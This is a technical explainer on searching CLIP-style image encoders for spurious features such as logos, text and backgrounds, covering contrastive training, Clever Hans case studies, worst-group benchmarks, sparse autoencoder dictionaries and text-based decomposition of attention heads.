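# Finding spurious features in CLIP image encoders with sparse dictionaries and automatic concept labels

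## What the search looks for in a CLIP image encoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains two neural networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that turns text into vectors, so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Developers now build classifiers and data filters on the image encoder and connect it to language models that answer questions about pictures, so a flaw in the encoder can affect many systems. The encoder may respond strongly to a watermark, to printed words, to the background or to the sex of the person in the photograph, and a classifier built on it may then use that property instead of the one its developers intended.

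### How caption matching trains the encoder

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs the image encoder outputs N vectors and the text encoder outputs N more; these vectors are the embeddings. The next step is to compare every image embedding u with every caption embedding v by their cosine similarity,

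cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The result is an N × N table with the N correct pairings on its diagonal. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ for a scaling constant that the model also learns. The loss for image i is then

−log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ).

This term is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to any other caption in the batch. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Training minimises the average of the two terms and uses no class labels.

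Zero-shot classification needs no further training or labelled examples. To sort pictures of vehicles, a user writes one short prompt per class, such as "a photo of a garbage truck", embeds the prompts, and assigns each image to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. A linear probe does need labelled examples, but training adjusts only w and b in f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b, where Φ(x) is the frozen encoder's embedding of image x. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, fits linear probes to frozen CLIP-style encoders to detect people trying to fool a face-recognition camera.

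An unwanted property can affect zero-shot classifiers and probes differently. It affects zero-shot classification only to the extent that it brings an image closer to one prompt than to another. A probe can put weight on any direction in the embedding that separates the training classes, even if no prompt would point in that direction.

Many current systems use SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, instead of OpenAI's original model. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that SigLIP replaces the competition among captions with a separate sigmoid loss for each image-caption pair, which trains the model to classify each pair as matching or not; SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and the prediction of masked parts of the image. *Where To Look?* (2026) describes SigLIP-based encoders as widely used in recent multimodal models. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) presents a small vision-language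 model with a SigLIP encoder, and *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), a second-hand source on this point, reports that the open models Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL also build on SigLIP. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tests several encoders, including SigLIP 2 and two other large members of the CLIP family, EVA-CLIP 18B and MetaCLIP 2.

Findings about OpenAI's 2021 encoders therefore need to be checked again on these related encoders, and in the kind of system where the encoder will be used. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, attached 70 varied encoders to each of three small language models with the same training recipe and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. An encoder's linear-probe accuracy correlated only moderately with that average (rank correlations between 0.48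 and 0.59).

### Why captions reward text, logos and faces

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) explain that CLIP responds strongly to text and faces because these identifying features often help to match an image with its caption. For example, if a batch contains forty photographs of trucks and one caption names the haulage firm painted on the door, the lettering helps to match that caption to its photograph, because the shape of a truck fits all forty captions about equally well. An encoder whose embedding carries the lettering will therefore have a lower loss. A logo helps in the same way when the caption names the brand, as does a face when the caption names the person.

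Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often web images give CLIP a chance to match a caption by reading text in the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, they ran a text-recognition model over nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public dataset of web images and captions. About 54.6% of the images contained text, and in roughly 60% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Across the whole dataset, about 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near-matches to allow for recognition errors.

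They then painted over the text and measured the similarity between image and caption again with one of OpenAI's CLIP models. The mean for images with text was 0.336. It fell to 0.297 with the text gone, but only to 0.326 when they painted over areas of the same kind in the wrong places, so most of the fall came from the missing text and not from damage to the picture. (Some images scored higher without their text.)

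The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to remove image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. If CLIP favours images whose text the caption repeats, this filter will have enriched the dataset in those images, and the 54.6% figure is weak evidence about the private data on which OpenAI trained. The figure is still highly relevant to later encoders trained on LAION-2B, such as OpenCLIP, which Lin and colleagues found had a stronger bias towards text than OpenAI's model. They also trained new models on selected parts of the dataset. Those trained on captions that repeat the image's text became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on ordinary image-text tasks.

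Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect more to the learning method than to the data, noting that two encoders trained without captions, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, did not respond to a logo that CLIP used. But those encoders also learned from different images, so the comparison does not isolate the method. In the LAION experiments, changing the data while keeping the method fixed changed the amount of bias. The method and the data are probably both necessary, because caption matching favours whatever appears in the captions, and web captions very often include words printed in the images.

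### When a feature is spurious

A spurious feature is a property of the image that helps prediction on the available data but is not part of what the task is about. The Clever Hans effect is a correct output reached through such a feature. The name comes from a horse that could supposedly do arithmetic and answered by scraping a hoof. According to Heise's *Smart Hans effect*, his answers were right, but he had learned to tell from his trainer when to stop. A test with the trainer present would not have revealed this. Test data from the same source as the training data have the same weakness, because the spurious feature helps just as much in the test.

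The definition of a spurious feature refers to a task, but an encoder has no single task. Printed text is a distraction for someone sorting trucks by type, but useful to someone searching for a company's vehicles. Yang and colleagues compared language models partly on tests of reading text in images, so an encoder that ignored text would have scored worse on those tests. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise acknowledge that features responding to humans may be useful for many tasks, though they harm a classifier for fish. Inspecting the encoder can show that it responds to faces, but whether that is a fault depends on the use. A search without task labels can therefore find only candidates for spurious features.

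### The evidence from X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues give the clearest evidence that CLIP image encoders contain spurious features. Their first case uses PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model trained further on radiology images and captions. To imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, they merged 2,597 negative chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a GitHub collection, 342 of them positive and 193 negative. A linear classifier on the frozen embeddings reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly but labelled 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub scans positive.

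The explanation method BiLRP starts from the dot product of two image embeddings and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among pairs of units, until every pair of patches (one from each image) has a share. Pairs with large shares make the two images similar in the embedding. For COVID-positive X-rays, the large shares fell on text-like annotations present in both images, not on signs of disease.

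It is easy to see how this would reach the classifier, which was a linear support vector machine. One can rewrite its output as

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + θ,

a weighted sum of the similarities between the new image x and the training images xᵢ. If the similarities come from annotations, so does the verdict. Most negative training scans came from the NIH and had their marks in the upper right corner. The negative scans from GitHub had different marks, so they were not similar enough to that large block of negatives and often landed on the positive side.

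The 40% figure is rough because it comes from ten mistakes on only 25 negative GitHub scans. Even if we treat the scans as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%. The evidence for the role of the annotations is also limited to heatmaps and the difference between the two sources, which also differ in hospital, scanner and decade. It doesn't include a test on scans with the annotations erased.

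The truck experiment found a smaller effect but is a better test, because it changes the image. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. BiLRP had shown that a textual logo in the lower left corner contributed to the similarity between pictures of garbage trucks, so the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test images. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a net loss of 18 correct classifications. SimCLR, BarlowTwins and a network trained directly on class labels each lost less than one percentage point. On the images with the logo, 55.1% of CLIP's mistakes were other kinds of truck classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. When the researchers removed the ten feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded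 most to text, accuracy was 85.0% both with and without the logo. Removing twenty lowered accuracy by about four points on both sets of images.

The result for fish was less clear. In the heatmaps for 16 classes of fish, CLIP's classifier responded to the face of the person holding the fish, but its accuracies do not show much harm. On a rebalanced set of pictures with people, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.8%. The network trained on class labels, whose heatmaps lay on the fish, fell almost as far, from 86.2% to 84.2%. CLIP did slightly worse on pictures without people, at 82.5%. BarlowTwins had a much larger drop on pictures with people, from 83.1% to 75.6%.

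All these figures come from the 2024 preprint. Its tables give 85.0% for the original truck images, but the text of its supplement gives 86.6%. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, states in its abstract that such effects significantly reduce downstream performance when the data shift, without giving numbers there.

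### Three claims to keep apart

A statement such as "CLIP uses logos to recognise garbage trucks" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The feature is represented: embeddings of images with the feature differ systematically from embeddings of images without it.
- The label is right: the word someone has attached to a part of the encoder names what makes that part respond.
- A prediction depends on the feature: if the feature changes and the rest of the image stays the same, the output changes.

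In the truck experiment, a two-dimensional map of the CLIP embeddings showed separate clusters for images with and without the logo, which supports the claim that the encoder represents the logo. The fall in accuracy supports the claim that predictions depend on it. A model can also represent a feature without depending on it much. In the fish experiment, even the network trained on class labels grouped pictures of people together in its embedding, but its classifier responded mainly to the fish.

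The label is the easiest of the three to accept without checking. In the X-ray data, the embeddings clustered by source more than by diagnosis. Someone might find a component that separates the two sources, see lettering in the images that activate it most, and label it "text annotation" when it actually responds to the exposure of an older machine. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can find such components but does not name them. Even a good label does not show that an output depends on the component. Testing that requires methods such as attribution (estimating the component's share in an output) and ablation (switching the component off).

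### Test datasets and worst-group accuracy

To score a search or a repair, researchers need data in which the spurious feature is already known. The two standard image datasets are Waterbirds and CelebA, usually used in the form given by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, since most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

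ISIC, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, provides a medical example of a spurious feature that occurs naturally in the data. The task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Many of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and a classifier can use the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Each combination of class and spurious attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the standard way and got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The worst group is so rare that its errors have little effect on the average.

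Worst-group accuracy depends on how the classifier is trained as well as on what the encoder provides. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the standard training with a strong penalty on large weights. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they kept the same kind of penalty but trained the classifier to minimise the loss of the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. A low worst-group accuracy therefore reflects the whole system and its training, and cannot be inferred from the encoder alone.

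Researchers still use both datasets, sometimes in modified form. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds and CelebA, on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, and on versions in which the make-up of the smallest group differs between training and test. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, a competing method, fell by about 34.7% when the smallest group differed in this way. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to identify the spurious attribute and label it in every test image. Researchers already have these labels for backgrounds they pasted in themselves, but someone must notice that the marks on an X-ray matter before anyone can label them.

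## Learning a sparse dictionary from CLIP activations

A search that starts without group labels has to divide the encoder's activations into components that a person can inspect one at a time. Researchers often use latents, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, as these components. They use latents instead of neurons (the individual numbers in an activation vector) because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

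### Superposition and mixed neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions in its activation space. An activation inside the CLIP model ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular, and web photographs contain far more kinds of thing than that. However, the same space has room for many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. Their overlaps rarely cause much confusion because any one photograph shows only a few things.

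For example, two neurons could represent three features, with truck along (1, 0), road along (−0.5, 0.87) and logo along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is then positive for trucks and negative for roads and logos, and the second is positive for roads and negative for logos, so neither tracks logos alone.

Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. If the truck feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the logo feature along (0.8, −0.6), two neurons represent two features, but each neuron responds to both. CLIP's loss does not penalize this mixing at the output, because it depends only on cosine similarities, which stay the same when all image and text embeddings rotate together.

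Dictionary methods assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond SAEs* that some concepts may have a curved or otherwise nonlinear structure, which no single direction would capture.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with d numbers. The autoencoder has m latents, usually several times as many as d. Its encoder computes one activation per latent,

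a = ReLU(W(x − b)),

where W is a learned m × d matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds up the latents' directions w₁, …, wₘ in proportion to their activations:

x̂ = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ.

In the L1 variant, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes small activations to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Implementations usually fix the length of every wⱼ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 autoencoder on CLIP embeddings, with 4,096 latents (four times the width of the embedding) and λ = 0.0001.

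The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should stay active. A top-k autoencoder avoids this by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so its loss needs only the reconstruction error. A batch version keeps the n × k largest activations across n inputs, so a complicated image can use more than k latents and a plain one fewer. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used the batch version with k = 30 on three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders.

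The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after nested dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to work without the rest. For nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, its reconstruction loss is

Σₛ ‖x − b − (a₁w₁ + … + aₛwₛ)‖², with s running over m₁, m₂, …, m.

The earliest latents appear in every term, so they tend to represent broad, common concepts. A latent in the last block affects only the last term. A rare watermark will probably end up in that block, if the dictionary includes it at all.

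### How a good reconstruction can lose a logo

Take an image whose activation is a sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, with weight 0.8 on truck, 0.5 on road and 0.1 on logo. Its squared norm is

0.8² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.90.

A top-2 code keeps truck and road, leaving the logo entirely in the error term x − x̂. The reconstruction has a squared norm of 0.89, or 98.9% of the original. An L1 code can also lose the logo. For perpendicular directions, the best L1 code subtracts λ/2 from each weight and sets any negative result to zero, so λ = 0.3 gives weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

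The missing 1.1% could still decide a classification. If a linear probe puts weight 1 on the truck direction and weight 10 on the logo direction, the truck adds 0.8 to its score and the logo adds 1.0. The autoencoder's loss doesn't reflect this because it measures only how much of the vector is missing.

Here the dictionary contained a logo direction, but the code left it out. In other cases, training may never produce such a direction. If one image in a thousand carries the logo, a latent for it reduces the average squared error by 0.01/1000 = 0.00001, about one part in 90,000 of the average squared norm. Almost any other use of that latent would reduce the loss more.

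The batch version of top-k sometimes keeps the logo. Suppose the truck image shares a batch with a picture of an empty road, which has weights of 0.9 on road and 0.05 on truck. With k = 2, the batch keeps its four largest activations: 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and the logo's 0.1. In a batch of crowded street scenes, larger activations from the other images would push the logo out again.

Downstream accuracy checks can also miss the loss, because they average over many images. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, replaced the activations of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model with reconstructions from Prisma, an openly released set of CLIP autoencoders. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet, by 0.5 points on pet breeds, and by 3.8 points on flower species. Flower species often differ in small details, so their larger drop would be expected if the reconstruction loses weak directions,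 but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a dictionary has captured rare artifacts. Running the downstream classifier on both x and x̂ for images with a known mark is a more informative check. If the mark changes the prediction on x but not on x̂, the information is in the error term. Ranking images by error and inspecting those with the largest errors may also help, but an error of 0.01 would not stand out.

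### A fixed vocabulary instead of a learned dictionary

The directions do not have to be learned. Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings*, use CLIP's own text embeddings. Their method, SpLiCE, starts from a list of frequent words and short phrases from web captions, embeds each with the text encoder, and makes the results the columns of a matrix C. For an image embedding z it then solves

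minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0.

The solution w gives a weight to each word, and most weights are zero. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each word embedding.

The method needs no training, and every direction already has a name. It can also describe a dataset by averaging the weights over each class. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, words for swimwear and underwear had noticeable weight in the class "woman" and far less in "man". Finding this bias didn't require anyone to suspect it in advance, but the vocabulary had to contain the words.

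A concept outside the vocabulary has no column in C. Suppose the list contains "truck" and "road" but not the name of the haulage firm. The closest word, "signage", has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the logo direction and 0 with the truck and road directions. Its dot product with the image above is then 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so any λ of 0.03 or more sets its weight to zero and leaves the logo in the error. A stronger logo would appear as a small weight on "signage", which is easy to overlook. Longer word lists help with logos, but many artifacts have no common name, such as the exposure of an old X-ray machine or the compression used by one hospital's archive.

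A learned dictionary can contain a direction for such an artifact, but its latents don't come with names, and the result depends on several choices made before training. SpLiCE is suitable for a quick first look at an encoder, while a learned dictionary is better suited to finding artifacts that nobody has thought of.

### Class token, patches and layers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries one activation vector, called a token, for each patch through its layers. ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. CLIP's transformers add a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. OpenAI's models compute the image embedding from only the last layer's class token.

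Patch activations give a better chance of finding a small watermark than the class token does. A mark that fills one patch can dominate that patch's activation. If the class token were a plain average of the patches, the mark would contribute only 1/196, or about 0.5%, of its original weight. Attention does not weight patches equally, and CLIP may well give text extra weight, but a mark that receives little attention weight will be weak in the class token. A background such as water or grass is more likely to survive the pooling because it covers many patches.

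Last-layer patch activations are poorly suited to explaining an OpenAI CLIP model's zero-shot classifications, because the embedding doesn't use them and changing them cannot change the prediction. However, SigLIP pools its patches into the embedding, and many multimodal language models take patch activations as input. One dictionary should therefore be trained on the activations that the downstream system receives, and a second on patches to look for small marks.

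Patch sampling also affects whether the dictionary learns a rare mark. Ro and colleagues trained on four random patches per image, so a mark that fills a single patch of ViT-B/16 has a 2% chance of being sampled. If one in a thousand of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images carried the mark, one pass would include about 24 marked patches among 4.8 million. The real exposure is probably higher because attention copies some information between patches. Using every patch, or sampling more from corners and edges, where watermarks usually are, would raise the chance of finding the mark.

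The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. Earlier layers have done less mixing, so local marks should be easier to separate there. The truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues fits this, since removing ten text-sensitive feature maps from an early layer cancelled the logo's effect. But later layers may discard what an early latent represents, and early layers may not yet represent properties of the whole scene. At the last layer, little computation remains between a class-token latent and the embedding, so the latent's contribution is easier to trace. There seems to be no systematic comparison of layers on hidden watermarks, so a cautious search would cover at least one middle layer and the last.

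### Local and whole-image latents

Even among patch latents, some respond to what is in the patch and others to the image as a whole. Ro and colleagues call this property information scope. To measure it for a latent, they take the five images that activate it most and cut two crops from each, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ. They scale the latent's activations over the overlap so that each crop gives a map summing to 1, then compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the grid and averaged over the five images.

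A latent for a watermark should have a low score, because its activation moves with the mark. Most latents scored low. The high-scoring group had 7,247 of 24,576 latents in ViT-B/16 (29%), 4,881 of 32,768 in ViT-L/14 (15%) and 10,445 of 32,768 in the ViT-L/14 that takes larger images (32%). Ro and colleagues set each encoder's boundary between the groups by looking at the histogram.

High-scoring latents respond mainly to outlier tokens, a few patches with unusually large norms that seem to hold information about the whole image. These tokens often appear in plain background areas and move when the crop shifts by one patch. The heatmap of a whole-image latent can therefore mislead someone looking for background features, since it may highlight a patch of sky even though the latent has nothing to do with sky. A latent for a real background texture can have a low score and be active on every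 patch of grass. Computing the score before reading a heatmap helps distinguish the two.

To find out what the two groups contribute, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch activations and trained new linear probes on the result.

| Encoder | Patches used | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | original | 74.8% | 25.9 |
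| | without local latents | 64.9% | 11.7 |
| | without whole-image latents | 75.5% | 26.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | original | 80.8% | 26.7 |
| | without local latents | 78.3% | 13.9 |
| | without whole-image latents | 81.3% | 26.4 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | original | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| | without local latents | 82.9% | 15.5 |
| | without whole-image latents | 82.1% | 24.0 |

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, clearly needs the local latents. Part of the difference between the local and whole-image groups may come from their size, since there are two to six times as many local latents and the experiment had no control that removed equal numbers from each group. The ImageNet results are less consistent. In the encoder for larger images, accuracy rose when either group was removed, so the whole-image latents alone are enough for good classification there. A search limited to latents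 with neat, local heatmaps would miss the whole-image latents and any diffuse cues they capture from lighting, scanner or scene.

### Width, sparsity and training images

A wider dictionary has more latents for rare features, so it should be more likely to have one for a watermark. But it can also split one concept across several latents. With Choi and colleagues' proposed method, a "golden retriever" latent in a dictionary four times as wide as the activation corresponded to six latents at sixteen times the width, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. A watermark could similarly split by position or colour, and switching off only one of those latents would then understate the watermark's effect. Splitting depends on the method, since L1 and top-k autoencoders learned almost the same retriever latent at both widths.

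Allowing more latents to be active keeps weaker directions. In the example above, k = 3 would have kept the logo. But each image then has more active latents to inspect, and each may be less meaningful. The number of active latents varies widely among published CLIP dictionaries. Ro and colleagues have about 30 per patch, while Qin and colleagues counted 916 per image for the Prisma autoencoder on ImageNet and more than 10,000 for one released by Gytis Daujotas.

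The images used to train the dictionary limit what it can contain. If none of them shows a particular mark, the loss does not reward learning a latent for it. A dictionary trained only on ImageNet is therefore poorly suited to finding the annotations on COVID X-rays. The images used to inspect a finished dictionary can also affect how many of its latents are active. On 1.2 million ImageNet images, 45.1% of the Prisma latents were active. On 800,000 more varied web images, the share rose to 54.8%, although Prisma had trained only on ImageNet. For the Daujotas autoencoder, the share barely changed, from 41.0% to 40.5%. Anyone auditing a particular application should include its own images in both training and inspection, and oversample sources that look unusual.

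The encoder's training data may affect how readable the latents are. Kempf and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. They report that autoencoders gave poorly interpretable latents for the models built on ImageNet-Captions, a small set consisting almost entirely of photographs, so they analysed models built on CC12M, a much larger web collection. They mention this only in a footnote, without a score, and either the size or the variety of the collections could explain the difference. The result suggests that latents may be harder to read when the encoder was trained on small or narrow data, but it doesn't show how much harder.

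Their measurements on the CC12M models are firmer. For each class, they measured how much the most important latents overlapped between one visual style and another. Adding varied styles to the encoder's training data raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Encoders trained on less varied data are therefore likely to have more latents that combine an object with a style, such as "dog in a photograph", which are harder to classify as either legitimate or spurious.

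### Dead latents, duplicates and random seeds

Some latents never become active after training. These dead latents reduce the effective size of the dictionary, and the remaining latents tend to represent common features. Kempf and colleagues reset dead latents every 500,000 training steps. Ro and colleagues added a second loss, which trains the dead latents with the highest potential activations to reconstruct the error x − x̂. This is promising for rare artifacts, because a logo that the dictionary fails to capture would remain in the error. As the Prisma figures show, a latent that is inactive on one image collection may be active on another, so it is worth testing on other images before discarding it.

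Duplicates are latents with nearly the same direction. They waste capacity and split a feature's activation among them, which makes each copy look less important than the feature is. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries on ViT-B/16, and their top-k autoencoders had at most a handful of duplicates in most settings. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks directions one after another, had 2,623 duplicates among its 12,288 latents.

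A more serious problem is that two autoencoders trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues measured this by pairing the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, then averaging the cosine similarity of the paired directions. A value of 1 means identical dictionaries. On ViT-B/16, agreement averaged over three widths and three sparsity levels was 0.67 for top-k, 0.56 for batch top-k and 0.37 for Matryoshka. For top-k, agreement varied with the settings as follows.

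| Width relative to activation | Active latents | Variance explained | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 32 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 8× | 64 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 8× | 128 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 16× | 32 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 16× | 64 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 16× | 128 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Doubling the width did not change the variance explained, but dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed much less. The batch version at 16× with 32 active latents explained 93% of the variance with an agreement of only 0.42. Many different dictionaries evidently reconstruct these activations about equally well, so we cannot use the reconstruction score to determine which of them, if any, contains the encoder's real features.

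Choi and colleagues tested the connection on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of those directions. Recovery was worse for large dictionaries and when some features were much rarer than others. With 3,072 true directions, the similarity between true and learned directions for top-k fell from 0.98 when all were equally common to 0.75 when their frequencies were most uneven. The rare directions were probably lost first, which would make features like watermarks harder to recover, but these averages over all directions do not prove it.

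Choi and colleagues' own method raised agreement on ViT-B/16 to 0.78. It solves a small optimisation problem for every input, in place of an encoder, to find the best activations for the current dictionary. It then corrects the shrinkage from the L1 penalty and penalises similar latents that are active together. Without that last penalty, agreement in one setting was 0.85, but the dictionary had 5,564 duplicates. Removing near-copies lowered agreement to 0.78, so agreement is only meaningful alongside a count of duplicates. The method takes more computation to train, and they have not tried it on models with billions of parameters.

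Part of the idea also works on a finished autoencoder. In the synthetic data, keeping an L1 autoencoder's dictionary and solving for better activations raised their correlation with the true ones from 0.83 to 0.98, though this helped little where the dictionary was poor. An encoder can therefore miss a latent that its dictionary contains. Recomputing the activations on suspicious images takes little compute and is a way to check for missed latents.

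When searching for spurious features, it is sensible to train dictionaries with at least three seeds and record how well each latent matches those from the other runs. A latent that recurs is less likely to be an accident of training, but one that appears only once may still respond to a real watermark that the other runs missed, so it is still worth testing. If each run independently had a 40% chance of learning a given rare artifact, the probability that at least one of three runs would learn it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

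## Reading attention heads and neurons through text

A search for spurious features can also use the encoder's own attention heads and neurons, without training a dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) decomposes the image embedding of a CLIP vision transformer into a sum of contributions from its layers, heads and patches. Each contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so comparing it with them can give words that describe it.

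### Why the embedding is a sum

Each layer of a vision transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's current activation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Let x₀ be the class token's starting vector, Aₗ what the attention in layer l adds to it, and Fₗ what the MLP adds. CLIP multiplies the final total by a matrix P to get the embedding u, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term:

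u = P x₀ + Σₗ P Aₗ + Σₗ P Fₗ.

The attention terms split further. Head h in layer l gives token i a weight α(i, l, h), and these weights sum to 1. It multiplies the token's activation z(i, l) by a fixed matrix W(l, h). The contribution of one token through one head is therefore

c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) · P W(l, h) z(i, l).

Adding these vectors over all tokens gives the contribution of a head, and adding them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch.

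The dot product with a text embedding splits in the same way. Suppose a photograph shows a landbird over water, and we subtract its score for "landbird" from its score for "waterbird". If a head that responds to shape contributes −0.03 to the difference, a head that responds to location contributes +0.05 and everything else cancels, the total is +0.02, and the classifier wrongly chooses "waterbird" because of the location head.

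Many CLIP models normalise the class token before multiplying it by P, which complicates the derivation because normalising includes dividing by the standard deviation of the token's entries. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the standard deviation measured on each image as a constant. The sum is then exact for that image, but it doesn't account for how removing a large contribution would change the standard deviation.

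Mean ablation shows which contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over a set of images. On OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of the first 20 attention layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. Each layer has 16 heads, so this leaves 64 heads to inspect.

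The patch contributions give a heatmap for any text. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heatmaps to separate object from background in 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. They labeled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. The heatmaps need careful interpretation because, by the last layers, a patch's activation also contains information from elsewhere in the image.

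### TextSpan step by step

TextSpan is their algorithm for describing a head. It works as follows.

1. Run a set of images through the encoder and store the head's contribution to each one.
2. Embed a pool of descriptions with the text encoder, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. Take the dot product of each description with every stored contribution, and compute its variance across the images.
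4. Record the description with the highest variance.
5. Subtract the component along that description's direction from all the contributions and all the other descriptions, then go back to step 3.

For example, suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool contains "desert" at (1, 0), "sand dunes" at (0.8, 0.6) and "blue tones" at (0, 1). Their variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so TextSpan records "desert" first. Step 5 then reduces the contributions to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and shortens "sand dunes" to (0, 0.6). The variance for "sand dunes" falls to 0.36, while that for "blue tones" stays at 1, so TextSpan records "blue tones" second. Without step 5, the list would fill with near-synonyms of "desert".

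Gandelsman and colleagues built the pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general characteristics of images, then prompting it by hand for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters.

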